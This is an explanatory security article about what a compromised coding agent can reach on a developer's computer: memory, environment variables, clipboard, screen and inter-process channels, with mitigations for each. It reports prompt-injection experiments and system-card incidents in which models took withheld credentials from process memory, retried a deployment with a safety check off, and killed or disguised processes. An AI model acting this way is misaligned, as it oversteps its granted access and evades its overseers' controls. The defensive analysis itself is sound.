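# What a compromised AI agent can reach on a developer's computer, and what limits it

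## An AI agent running with the developer's authority

A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it read and write files, run commands and use the network on a developer's behalf. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Developers usually run these agents on their own computers and under their own accounts, alongside a browser, a password manager, a chat program and a cloud provider's command-line tools. An agent needs almost none of these to fix a failing test, but it can reach most of them because a program normally runs with the permissions of the user who starts it, a rule decades older than language models. This matters when the agent is compromised, meaning that its actions no longer serve its user, whether because of an attacker's text, tampered software or the model's own conduct.

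### From a request to a running command

A language model only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, carries out the actions the model proposes and applies permission rules to them. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running the test suite. The harness carries out the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls before the model returns a final answer and the turn ends.

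Permission rules apply after the model proposes a command and before the command runs. The harness may run the command at once, ask the developer for approval, or refuse. Once allowed, the command runs outside the harness. *ParseGap* (2026) examined eight coding agents, including Codex, and found that all of them pass the approved text to an ordinary system shell, the same program that runs what a person types into a terminal.

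The resulting process belongs to the developer's account. The operating system's kernel, which controls access to files, memory and devices, therefore treats it like any other process of the logged-in user and makes the same checks it would make if the developer had typed the command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

Besides the shell, many agents use tools from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools and services. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox (limits, enforced from outside the agent, on what a process may read, write, run or contact), but Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to supply their own guardrails. There is also little separation inside the harness. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026),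 an audit of personal agents such as OpenClaw, found that every stage of the program, from taking in untrusted text to acting on the machine, runs with the full privileges of the person who launched it. An attacker who exploits a fault in any one stage can therefore act with all of that person's privileges.

### Users on desktops, applications on phones

Linux is a multi-user system, and its basic security aim is to protect users from one another. The Android Open Source Project's *System and kernel security* lists first the rule that user A cannot read user B's files. This scheme makes little distinction between programs, because each one runs with the permissions of the user who started it. *Android Architecture*, a chapter from an O'Reilly book on application security, gives the example of a game installed on a Windows or Linux desktop. The system would let the game open the user's financial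 files, browsing history and photographs, because the game runs as that user.

On Linux, Claude Code stores its access keys in a file that only the owning user may read or write, according to Anthropic's security documentation. That setting is correct, and it keeps out other people with accounts on the machine. But it allows access to every program the owner runs, including any command the agent runs. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) points out that a hostile agent could therefore leak the token it uses to reach its own model.

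Phones, by contrast, isolate apps from one another. Android gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process, so the kernel separates two apps just as it would separate two users. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* calls this "decades-old UNIX-style user separation". On an iPhone, all third-party apps run under one shared, unprivileged account. Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* explains that they are separated by a sandbox around each app and signed declarations of what the app may use. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) states the principle behind Android's version, which is that an action should go ahead only if the user, the platform and the app's developer all consent. Traditional systems consider only the user, and treat a program's request as the user's wish.

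Browsers similarly separate websites. A page from one site cannot ordinarily read another site's data, and the browser controls which cookies go to which site. The browser enforces these rules on web pages, not on other programs running under the same account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, notes that the kernel can restrict which files a browser writes but cannot interpret cookies.

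macOS now checks individual applications before they can access some kinds of data. Access to other resources still generally depends on the permissions of the user account running the application.

### Ambient authority

Security engineers call this kind of permission ambient authority. A program has it because of the account it runs under and doesn't have to request it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) traces the objection to this back to Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who wrote in 1975 that a program should have the least privilege its job requires and that "the default situation is lack of access". Coding agents instead inherit access to the developer's files, credentials and network by default when they are installed, and then read text written by strangers.

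Developers accepted ambient authority for decades because most of their programs did one thing. A compiler may have permission to read the developer's email, but nothing in its code makes it do so, and an attacker who wants it to must find a flaw or replace the program. An agent's next command, however, depends on whatever text it has just read. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that static permissions apply equally to an action the developer requested and to one that malicious content triggered.

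An attacker may therefore not need a software flaw. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where an agent has shell access and credentials are available to any command it runs. Instructions hidden in a project's documentation lead the agent to send those credentials out. Each component works as its makers intended, so keeping software up to date does not prevent this attack.

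### How an agent comes to act against its user

The best-studied route is prompt injection, in which the agent reads a source file, bug report, web page or chat message containing text that the model follows as if it came from the user. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to models receiving the developer's request and a stranger's file in one stream of tokens, with no structural boundary between them. Training models to ignore instructions found in data reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Even a model that obeyed no planted instructions could go wrong. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that forged information about where data came from can mislead an agent that is still doing its user's task.

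Tampered software is a more traditional route. Agents load extensions, MCP servers, rule files and "skills" (packages of instructions, sometimes with code, for particular tasks), and they install the same third-party packages as human developers. A poisoned package can work without manipulating the model, because its code runs as the user on installation or first use. A poisoned skill can contain both ordinary malware and text that steers the agent. Liu and colleagues report that publishing a skill required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account, with no code signing or security review.

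Malware already on the machine can also start an installed agent and give it a task. The desktop rule does not prevent this, because the malware runs as the user and the user may run the agent. The malware gains no new permissions, but it gains a search tool that can interpret what it finds. The activity also comes from a program that the developer trusts and may already have exempted from prompts.

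Finally, the model may overstep without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases from an internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. A third met an authentication error and began searching the machine for other credentials without asking. Anthropic attributes these cases to overeagerness, which it distinguishes from honest mistakes about how far an action's effects would spread and from misalignment, in which a model pursues a goal of its own. When it wrote the article, Anthropic had not seen misalignment in practice.

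### How often injection succeeds

Liu and colleagues tried to measure how often the first of these routes works, using a test system named AIShellJack. They used 314 malicious tasks covering 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do after they get into a system. They hid each task in a coding rule file, a style guide of the kind that developers download and give to their agents. The test system then opened a real open-source project in Cursor or GitHub Copilot, asked for a routine job and recorded the commands that the agent ran. Across five projects and several models, the agent carried out the hidden task in 41% to 84% of tests.

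The fuller account of the experiment, by Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, shows what stands behind that range. All the figures for Copilot, and for named models in Cursor, come from a single TypeScript project:

| Harness and model | Hidden task carried out |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic model choice | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor, Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
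| Copilot, Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The two results for Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by 36 percentage points. The harness made at least as much difference as the choice of model. Success also varied with the aim of the attack. In Cursor's automatic mode, attacks succeeded 91% of the time when the task was only to survey the machine, 68% when it was to get credentials, and 56% when it was to send data out, though the last figure is based on only nine different tasks.

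Several design choices raise the reported success rates. The researchers switched on automatic approval, so no human could refuse a command. This also happens in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. The scoring also counted partial execution as success. When two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, 89.6% of the successes had run to completion. Applying that rate would lower the top figure from 84% to about 75%. Each test also ran only once, with wording that suited the models. In a side experiment with 20 tasks, rewriting the developer's request changed the results little, while rewriting the injected text produced anywhere from 19 successes to none.

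More importantly, the researchers planted these attacks themselves, so the success rates don't measure how often developers encounter poisoned files. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk, which found critical security issues in 13.4% of 3,984 skills from the largest public registry. This is the article's closest measure of prevalence, but it covers only one registry and one type of file.

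The models are also from mid-2025, and newer ones resist injection much better. In July 2026 the firm Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded in Codex's comparable mode, and 19.03% succeeded with full access and no reviewer. The scenarios differ from the 2025 ones, so the two sets of figures can't be used to measure a trend, but it would be wrong to quote 84% as the present risk.

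Quoting zero would also be wrong, because the attacks were a fixed set, tuned against an older Claude model. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that within weeks the security researcher Johann Rehberger had devised his own attack, which by his account worked 80% of the time. A fixed set of attacks doesn't measure resistance to someone who can study the defence and try again.

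### Three adversaries

How much protection a barrier gives depends on what the agent does after the barrier stops it, so it helps to distinguish three kinds of adversary by how they respond.

A confused agent has misunderstood the task or the machine. Its aims don't conflict with the user's, and a clear refusal or a question to the developer will usually correct it. The agent in Anthropic's log that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction nearly fits this description.

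An agent steered by a fixed instruction follows a plan that an attacker wrote in advance without seeing the machine. If the plan needs a missing tool or a file the agent cannot reach, the attack fails at that step. Small differences between computers can stop it, as can obstacles that would only briefly delay a skilled intruder.

A capable, adaptive agent learns from a refusal and looks for another way to reach the same goal. There is good evidence that current agents can do this. When an injected task told an agent running on a 2025 model to find cloud credentials, Liu and colleagues observed it start by searching the whole disk, recognise that this was inefficient, and narrow the search without further instruction. In 2026, during OpenAI's internal training and evaluation, agents with some safeguards switched off got around their network restrictions and broke into systems at Hugging Face,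 a company that hosts AI models, to complete the tasks they had been set. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* stresses that no outside attacker directed them.

How an agent was compromised often doesn't predict which of these adversaries it will resemble. An injected sentence can produce a clumsy attack if it spells out a command, or a persistent one if it gives a strong model a goal to pursue. Overeager agents adapt too. When a safety check failed during a deployment, one agent in Anthropic's log tried again with the check turned off. A defender who wants a guarantee therefore has to plan for the adaptive agent.

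### The test for a meaningful limit

To work against that agent, a limit must be enforced by something the agent cannot alter, and it must hold even if the agent knows the full policy.

Both conditions come from ordinary systems security. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as an untrusted component, as a kernel treats any process, and for enforcing rules in a separate part of the system that checks every request and withstands deliberate attack. The rules should hold whether a forbidden action results from manipulation, error or a misaligned goal. The second condition resembles Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century principle that a cipher should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Anyone can read Android's source code, for example, yet escaping its application sandbox on a properly configured phone still generally requires breaking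 the kernel.

Many familiar protections on a developer's machine fail this test. Telling the model to stay inside the project folder fails because it relies on the model, which may itself be compromised. Claude Code's folder boundary is a little stronger because, in manual mode, the harness prompts the developer before its file tools go outside the folder. But according to Anthropic, an approved shell command can still write anywhere the user's account can. Commands that run under the developer's account can also change settings stored under that account, unless something else protects them. Through one such flaw in GitHub Copilot, injected text could lead the assistant to turn on automatic approval for its own commands.

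Lists of forbidden commands tend to fail the second condition because they match a command's wording, and an agent with access to the list can look for other wording with the same effect.

A second model that reviews each action is worth having because it prevents many accidents, but it does not set a boundary on what the agent can do. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations from its reviewer so that the agent cannot use them to persuade the reviewer. After outside testers had probed the reviewer and Anthropic had strengthened it, it still missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks. An agent that knows how the reviewer judges actions can choose attacks that the reviewer is likely to miss.

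A separate user account for the agent meets both conditions in principle. The kernel enforces the separation, and knowing the rule does not help anyone get past it. In practice, a sufficiently capable agent may find a flaw in the enforcing mechanism or a shared service that the rule doesn't cover. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* responds that such failures show incomplete enforcement, which engineers can repair. That seems right, but a machine remains vulnerable until the repair is made. The test rules out limits that could not work, but it does not measure how well the remaining ones work.

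### One laptop

A developer might be working on a laptop with an unlocked password store and a browser logged in to email, the site that hosts the company's code and a few administration pages. A cloud provider's command-line tool has an active session, so it can act on the company's servers without a fresh login. A container service is running in the background, ready to start the packaged environments where the developer tests software.

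Suppose a developer starts a coding agent in a project folder, under their usual account, and asks it to fix a failing test. The task requires the folder, the test program and perhaps a package from the internet, but the account provides access to much more. The browser and the cloud tool authenticate with stored secrets, many of which are bearer tokens that grant access to whoever presents them. The developer has already entered the password for the password store, which may not require it again.

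The container service is a local daemon, a background program that acts on requests from other programs. Such daemons often run with administrator rights. If this one accepts requests from any program running under the developer's account, the agent can use it to do things the developer's own account isn't allowed to do.

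## Memory and environment of other running programs

Encryption on disk protects a secret only until a program needs it. A password manager cannot fill in a login form with encrypted text, so it decrypts the password and holds it in memory, at least briefly. A cloud provider's command-line tool has to put its bearer token into a request in readable form before the request is encrypted. The password manager, the browser and the cloud tool on the developer's laptop may therefore all hold working credentials in memory while the agent is fixing its test. Well-written programs overwrite a password soon after using it, but a program that stays logged in needs its session token repeatedly.

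Other secrets are stored in environment variables, which are named pieces of text that a program receives from the program that started it. If a developer sets one in a terminal, every program started from that terminal gets a copy and normally passes it on to the programs it starts. *The Twelve-Factor App*, an influential guide to building web services, recommends storing configuration this way, including credentials, to keep them out of source code that someone might later publish. This is good advice about source code, but following it also spreads plain-text passwords to programs that don't need them.

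A coding agent started from such a terminal receives its own copy of the environment variables set there. The operating system doesn't stop the agent from reading them, because a program may always read its own environment. The rules below apply only to secrets that other programs hold.

### Why one program may inspect another

Developers need to look inside running programs, so Linux, macOS and Windows each provide a permitted way to do it. A debugger pauses a program, shows the values it is working with and lets the developer change them. Profilers and crash reporters need some of the same access.

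Debugging access usually includes writing to memory as well as reading it. A compromised agent with that access could copy a secret off the machine (extraction). Even if copying is prevented, the agent could make the program that holds the secret perform actions that rely on it (use).

The three systems differ mainly in whether sharing a user account is enough to get in.

### Linux

Most Linux debuggers use a mechanism called ptrace. According to its manual page, the kernel compares the user and group IDs of the debugger and the target process and, in the basic case, allows access if they match. A process with a special tracing privilege, which ordinarily only the administrator has, can skip this check. A program can also block inspection by other programs running under the same account. OpenSSH's ssh-agent, which holds login keys, does this, but most programs don't.

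Yama, a security module in the Linux kernel, narrows the rule because, as its documentation explains, an attacker who took over, for example, a user's chat program could otherwise attach to that user's browser or remote-login sessions and collect more credentials. A compromised coding agent could do the same under the basic rule.

Yama has four settings. The open setting leaves the basic rule unchanged. Under the restricted setting, a process may attach only to its own descendants or to a process that has named it as its debugger. The admin-only setting requires the tracing privilege, and the strictest setting forbids all attaching until the machine restarts. Ubuntu ships with the restricted setting, while Fedora has long shipped with the open one so that debuggers work without setup.

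With the restricted setting, a command the agent runs cannot attach to the browser or the password manager, because it did not start them. It can still attach to programs it starts.

Yama checks attempts to attach to a process, but it does not check attempts to read the process's starting environment, which Linux treats as a lesser kind of access. Even under Yama's strictest setting, a program can generally read the environment variables that the same user's other programs received at startup, unless those programs have blocked inspection.

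### macOS

On macOS, a process's task port is a handle that gives its holder control over that process's memory and execution. Even when both programs run under the same account, the one requesting the port generally has to run as administrator, or be a debugger that has both Apple's debugging entitlement (a signed declaration of what a program may do) and the user's authorisation.

Programs can also opt in to the hardened runtime, which Apple's developer documentation says works with System Integrity Protection (SIP) to prevent code injection and tampering with a program's memory. A debugger can't attach to a hardened program unless the program's developer signed it with an entitlement that allows debugging. Apple requires the hardened runtime for notarisation, the malware check that software from outside the App Store normally has to pass, and won't notarise a program with that entitlement.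 So while SIP is on, even an administrator can't use a debugger to inspect most browsers and password managers on a Mac. SIP also protects Apple's own processes, and a user can turn it off only after restarting into the recovery system.

The developer's own software is less well protected. Apple's Xcode gives debug builds the entitlement that lets debuggers attach, and command-line programs compiled on the machine usually lack the hardened runtime. Apple also offers a setting that lets developers use its debuggers without typing a password each time. A half-finished server running with real credentials may therefore be much easier to inspect than a password manager on the same computer. The hardened runtime protects code and memory, so it may not hide environment variables.

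### Windows

Windows has separate rights for reading a process's memory, writing to that memory and ending the process. According to Microsoft's documentation on process security, Windows checks each request for access against the target process's access-control list. By default, this list gives full access to the account that created the process. A program running under the developer's account can therefore normally read the memory of the developer's other programs. That memory includes their environment variables, so the program can normally read those too.

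Integrity levels add a second check. Ordinary programs run at medium integrity, and programs started as administrator run at high. A medium process cannot read the memory of a high one, even if the access-control list allows it. This stops an ordinary agent from reading the memory of an administrator's terminal, but it does not protect the browser's memory from the agent, because both run at medium.

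Protected processes are the most secure, because Windows blocks other programs from accessing their memory, even programs running with administrator rights. However, this protection requires special signatures, and Microsoft reserves it for certain system components and security products, so an ordinary password manager cannot use it.

### The defaults compared

| System | Can a program read the memory of another under the same account? | What has stronger protection | What loosens the rule |
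|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, Yama open or absent | Usually yes | Programs that close themselves to inspection | Granting the tracing privilege |
| Linux, Yama restricted | Only its own descendants, or programs that name it as their debugger | The same programs | Returning Yama to the open setting for debugging; granting the tracing privilege |
| macOS | Not by sharing an account alone | Hardened programs and Apple's own processes | Debug builds; password-free debugging; turning SIP off |
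| Windows | Usually yes, at the same integrity level | Programs started as administrator; protected processes | Running the agent as administrator |

Where these rules block access, they meet the earlier test for a meaningful limit, as long as the agent cannot become administrator. An agent could use a container service like the one on the example laptop to undo the Linux settings entirely.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the withheld credentials

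An agent may look in these places without an attacker directing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company gave only to selected partners for defensive security work, reports that in several cases earlier versions of the model inspected the memory of running processes and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. The credentials were for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's own API.

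In one episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a cryptographic signature showing who had made it. The model had no signing credentials and said so. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model searched the files and the environment of the process supervising it for tokens, then tried to extract them from that process's memory. The user had not asked for any of this, though the reply suggested that there was a way to sign the change.

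In a separate incident, the model altered a running MCP server to try to change the external address it sent data to. The model was trying to use the server rather than extract information from it. If the attempt had worked, the server would have kept running with its existing access but sent its output elsewhere.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during the signing episode. Patterns that its researchers associate with security risks and data leaks appeared when the model first inspected the other process, and grew stronger as it searched that process's memory. When the researchers amplified a related pattern, for unsafe and risky code, the model largely stopped looking for credentials. Anthropic concluded that the model had some awareness that its actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but found no clear evidence that it knew they were wrong. Anthropic speculates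 that the drive to finish the user's task outweighed the model's assessment of the risk.

Warnings did not reliably prevent these incidents. Some of those involving process data happened after the harness had sent the model an explicit instruction not to work around an obstacle.

### How Anthropic noticed

The company had tried to catch this kind of problem before releasing the first version to its staff on February 24, 2026. It kept the model out of internal coding tools for 24 hours while several teams tested it. The teams found no sign of a coherent misaligned goal and recommended going ahead. The company discovered the most worrying behaviour only later, by monitoring internal use.

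Anthropic gives several reasons why testing missed the behaviour. Its automated tests could not easily reproduce long working sessions on networked computers, where the behaviour occurred. The behaviour was also rare, so finding it took many sessions. Finally, a 24-hour limit led the testers to focus on the most blatant failures.

Monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That figure covers every kind of workaround, most of which had nothing to do with memory. A developer may see a higher rate per task. If a completion is a single model response, a task that takes a hundred responses could have up to a 1% chance of including an attempt. Anthropic says the attempts were often ineffective and never subtle. They were most common when the model lacked access its task required, or when a fault stopped it from working.

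Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was using unwanted means to pursue its assigned task, rather than pursuing a hidden goal. This distinction matters for predicting what an agent will do next, but much less for protecting the credential. Anthropic wrote that the final version still took reckless shortcuts in lower-stakes settings but had not shown the same severe misbehaviour. It said the tendencies did not seem to be completely absent, and urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that was hard to reverse.

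The incidents show that a capable model may search another program's memory without an attacker telling it to, but they are weak evidence of how often the search would succeed on an ordinary laptop. The count is given only as "several cases", with no total, and the model was working on Anthropic's systems, in one episode under a supervising process that it could inspect. The same attempt against a hardened password manager should fail on a Mac but might succeed on a Linux laptop with Yama in its open setting.

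An agent on a typical laptop may also have less reason to try reading process memory. In the signing episode, the model turned to memory last, after files and environment variables, and many developers leave usable credentials in one of those two. Process memory becomes more important once a defender has moved the secrets out of those easier places and into a separate program.

### Later models

Later system cards describe the same general tendency, though not the same technique. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, found that Mythos 5 got around restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview. None of its examples from internal monitoring involves reading another program's memory, but in one, several copies of Mythos 5 working on mathematics problems had accidentally started in the same workspace and were competing for shared resources. Some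 of them shut down the others' processes and disguised their own to avoid the same treatment. A rule that lets a user's programs stop one another applies regardless of which agent started them.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again reported workarounds in less than 0.01% of monitored completions, a rate probably lower than for Mythos 5. Its examples from internal use do not involve process memory either.

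The September evidence on the underlying habit of looking for credentials is mixed. Anthropic screened training sessions for clear cases of the model searching for or using credentials that it should not have. Mythos 5.1 had no such cases on a fixed set of tasks also given to earlier models. Across its whole training mix, which included newer tasks, the rate was 0.43%, including attempts the model abandoned by itself. A separate test put models in front of a login screen without giving them a password. Every Claude model tried to guess one or otherwise get hold of credentials in every run. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks had accidentally rewarded this, and removed those tasks from future training.

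The published examples include no new memory case, which is mildly reassuring, but earlier tests also missed the April incidents. In a later post on incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that reliably finding the most concerning behaviour before release "remains challenging". A defender should assume that an agent that lacks a credential may look for one.

### Closing the gap

The broadest fix is to run the agent under its own user account. By default, all three systems prevent one ordinary account from reading the memory of another account's programs. On Linux, using a separate account also protects environment variables, which Yama does not protect.

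If the agent has to share the developer's account, stricter debugging rules help on some systems. On Linux, the restricted Yama setting interferes little with debugging, because a developer can still start a program under a debugger. The admin-only setting is safer but requires administrator rights for everyday debugging, so it suits machines where people rarely debug. On a Mac, the important steps are to leave SIP on and to give debug builds test credentials instead of real ones. Windows has no equivalent setting for ordinary programs. Starting the agent from a normal terminal there prevents it from accessing administrator processes, but only a stronger boundary, such as a separate account, will prevent it from accessing the browser.

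Another option on Linux is to run the agent in a container, which normally has its own process list that omits the host's programs. The agent then has no ordinary way to refer to them. Some debugging setups give the container the host's list or grant it the tracing privilege, which removes much of the benefit. Linux can also hide processes on the host from users who don't own them, but an agent running as their owner can still see them.

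A common way to keep secrets from an agent is to give them to a broker, a trusted program that holds the credentials and performs approved operations on the agent's behalf. As the signing episode shows, this doesn't work if the agent can read the broker's memory. The broker therefore needs to run outside the set of processes the agent can see, and preferably under a different account.

None of these measures affects what the agent receives in its own environment. The manual for systemd, which starts background services on most Linux machines, warns against passing secrets in environment variables, partly because programs pass them on to other programs that should not have them. The harness or a launcher can start the agent with only the variables the task needs. Moving a password from a variable into a file under the same account achieves little, since the agent can read the file too. A program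 that needs a long-lived secret can receive it directly from a broker or from a service running under another account.

If a task requires the agent to have a credential, the developer can choose one that is of little use to anyone else. For the failing test on the example laptop, a password to a disposable test database would probably be enough.

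## The clipboard, the screen and the channels between programs

When a developer copies a password from a password manager, it goes onto the clipboard, which other programs can often read. Revealing the password puts it on the screen. Keeping an agent out of the password manager's memory doesn't protect the password in either place. Programs also send each other requests, and some of the programs that answer have more authority than the agent. On the example laptop, the most important of these is the container service.

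### The clipboard

The clipboard lets programs exchange text even if they weren't designed to work together. Traditionally, a program could read it at any time, whether or not the user had pasted anything. Clipboard managers, which keep a history of what the user has copied, rely on this, and so does a good deal of malware.

In X11, the window system that Linux desktops used for decades, copied text stays in the program it was copied from rather than in a central store. That program supplies the text to any program on the same display that requests it. Programs on the display can also register to be notified when the user copies something new. A command that an agent runs from a terminal normally inherits the details it needs to connect to the display.

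Wayland has replaced X11 on most mainstream Linux desktops. Its compositor, the program that puts windows on the screen, offers the clipboard only to the program whose window has keyboard focus. A command running in the background has no such window, so it isn't offered the clipboard. However, several compositors, including KDE's, support an extension that lets clipboard managers read the clipboard without focus. If the compositor lets any program use this extension, a background command can read the clipboard too.

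macOS, too, long let any program read the clipboard without alerting the user. In 2025 Apple told developers to prepare for an alert that appears when a program reads the clipboard without the user having pasted, and let them test it in macOS 15.4. Where the alert is active, the user can refuse the read. A developer who allows a terminal to read the clipboard should assume that programs started in that terminal can read it too.

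Windows lets every ordinary desktop program in a login session read the clipboard and watch it for changes. Integrity levels stop these programs from reading the memory of an administrator's terminal, but text copied from that terminal goes onto the same clipboard, where they can read it. If the user turns on clipboard history, Windows also keeps earlier copied items, so a password may stay available long after the developer has copied something else.

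Password managers often clear the clipboard after a short delay, and on Windows they can ask the system to leave an entry out of the history. These measures defeat a program that reads the clipboard once at a random moment, but they do much less against one that watches for changes, because the password is there for at least a few seconds.

A compromised agent could also write to the clipboard. Malware has for years replaced copied cryptocurrency addresses with the attacker's own. On a developer's machine, the more worrying target is a command the developer is about to paste into a terminal with administrator privileges. If the agent changed that command, the developer would run it with privileges the agent lacked.

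Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox, which makes the clipboard harder to reach. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the sandbox is off by default, covers only shell commands and is unavailable on native Windows. Anthropic warns that clipboard programs can fail inside it, but lists this under troubleshooting and gives users another way to copy the agent's output. Anthropic treats these failures as an inconvenience, so defenders shouldn't rely on them to protect the clipboard.

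### The screen, the keyboard and the mouse

X11 also lets any connected program capture other programs' windows, read what the user types, and send simulated keystrokes and clicks.

Wayland's core protocol allows none of this. On GNOME and KDE, a program that wants to record the screen normally goes through a portal, a separate service that asks the user which window or screen to share. Some smaller compositors let any program capture the screen, so a defender can't tell what an agent can see just from knowing that the computer uses Wayland.

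Windows lets ordinary programs capture the screen without the user's approval. A program can exclude its own window from captures, and some password managers do this. Windows also blocks programs from sending simulated keystrokes or clicks to a program at a higher integrity level. By default, the prompt for administrator approval appears on a separate desktop that ordinary programs cannot capture or control.

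macOS requires the user's permission for both. Screen Recording lets an application capture other applications' windows. Accessibility, which Apple designed for assistive software, lets an application read the text and buttons in other windows and operate them.

Computer-use agents, which work by looking at screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes, generally need both the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions on a Mac. With these, the agent can see any message or password on display and click through an administration page in a browser where the developer is already logged in. Keeping the session token secret doesn't prevent this, because the agent can use the logged-in session without extracting the token.

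Anthropic notes that Claude Code's computer-use feature runs on the developer's actual desktop, with a permission prompt for each application. macOS can't limit its Accessibility permission to particular target applications, so the harness has to enforce the list of approved applications itself. This will restrain a confused agent, but an attacker who takes over the harness can use its macOS permission to control any application.

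Moving the agent off the desktop doesn't necessarily remove this access. *How Grok Bot 0.18.0 Works* (Alvarez, 2026) analyzes a Mac application whose agent runs in a separate environment called the box. A daemon on the Mac carries out the agent's local actions, and a proxy lets the box use the owner's hardware security key to log in to websites. The separation may protect the Mac's memory from the agent, but the daemon and the proxy are designed to give the agent some of the Mac's authority.

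### Permissions given to a terminal

A coding agent may have these macOS permissions without asking for them. When a command-line program requests access to something protected, macOS usually attributes the request to the application that started the program, often the terminal. A developer who once let the terminal record the screen, perhaps for a screenshot script, has also let commands run by an agent in that terminal record it.

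Apple chose this design because users recognise their terminal but would struggle to judge separate prompts for dozens of small tools with unfamiliar names. The drawback is that one approval also covers programs installed later.

A developer can start the agent from a second terminal application that has no special permissions, so that the agent doesn't accidentally inherit the permissions given to the first. This is weaker against an adaptive agent, which may be able to open the first terminal and have it run a command unless a sandbox prevents the agent from opening other applications.

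### How one program gets another to act

Programs send each other requests through inter-process communication, or IPC. Suppose a settings window asks a network service to join a Wi-Fi network. The window connects to a channel that the service has opened. The operating system or a message bus then supplies facts about the sender, such as its user account and process number. The service checks these against its rules and may ask the user for a password. If the request is allowed, the service makes the change itself.

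During that last step, the kernel checks the service's permissions, not the settings window's. If the service runs as administrator, the kernel will allow almost anything it tries, so the service's own check is the only thing that prevents an ordinary program from using an administrator's powers.

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. The name comes from a 1988 article by the computer scientist Norm Hardy about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write to the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the system's billing file. Users could choose where the compiler put its debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the output overwrote the billing records.

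A modern version might involve an update helper that runs as administrator and installs any file another program names. If the helper accepts requests from any program, a compromised agent can request the installation of a harmful file. Checking the sender's user account doesn't help, because the agent runs under the developer's account. Checking which program sent the request is better, but it fails if the agent can load its own code into the trusted program or control that program from outside.

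A coding agent under prompt injection is a confused deputy because it follows an attacker's instructions with the developer's authority. If it then misleads a privileged service into misusing its own authority, that service becomes a second confused deputy, and the result is one that neither the developer nor the service's maker intended.

### The channels on each system

| Channel | Who may connect | What the system or receiver checks | What a program started from a terminal gets |
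|---|---|---|---|
| D-Bus session bus (Linux) | Normally, programs under the same account | Usually little beyond the account | The same access as the developer's other programs |
| D-Bus system bus (Linux) | Programs under any local account | The bus's policy, and often a separate authorisation service | The standing of the developer's login session |
| XPC (macOS) | One application for a private service; potentially any program for a shared one | The sender's code signature and entitlements, if the service's developer wrote a check | The standing of its own signature, not the terminal's |
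| Apple Events (macOS) | Most programs, with the user's consent | Whether the user has let this application control that one | Usually the terminal's consents |
| Named pipes (Windows) | Accounts that the pipe's creator allows | The client's account and integrity level | The terminal's account and integrity level |
| COM (Windows) | Accounts that the component's settings allow | The same, sometimes with an administrator prompt | The terminal's account and integrity level |

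D-Bus is the standard message bus on Linux desktops. Its session bus connects the programs of one logged-in user and puts few limits on the messages they send each other. Through it, a program can request passwords from a password store or have a service start another program. A sandbox that restricts an agent's file access but leaves this bus open is therefore weak, because the agent can get a service outside the sandbox to act for it.

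The system bus is stricter, and by default it blocks requests to a service unless a policy allows them. Many services then use polkit to determine whether the user must enter a password. Polkit's rules often let a person sitting at the machine do more than a remote user. A command that the agent starts in the developer's terminal normally belongs to the developer's local session, so polkit treats it as if the developer had run it.

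XPC, Apple's system for requests between a program and its helpers, allows more precise checks. A helper can require the sender to have a particular developer's signature, which an agent's own script wouldn't have. But each developer has to write this check, and security researchers have repeatedly found privileged helpers in which it was missing or wrong. Some identified the sender by its process number, which macOS can later assign to another program.

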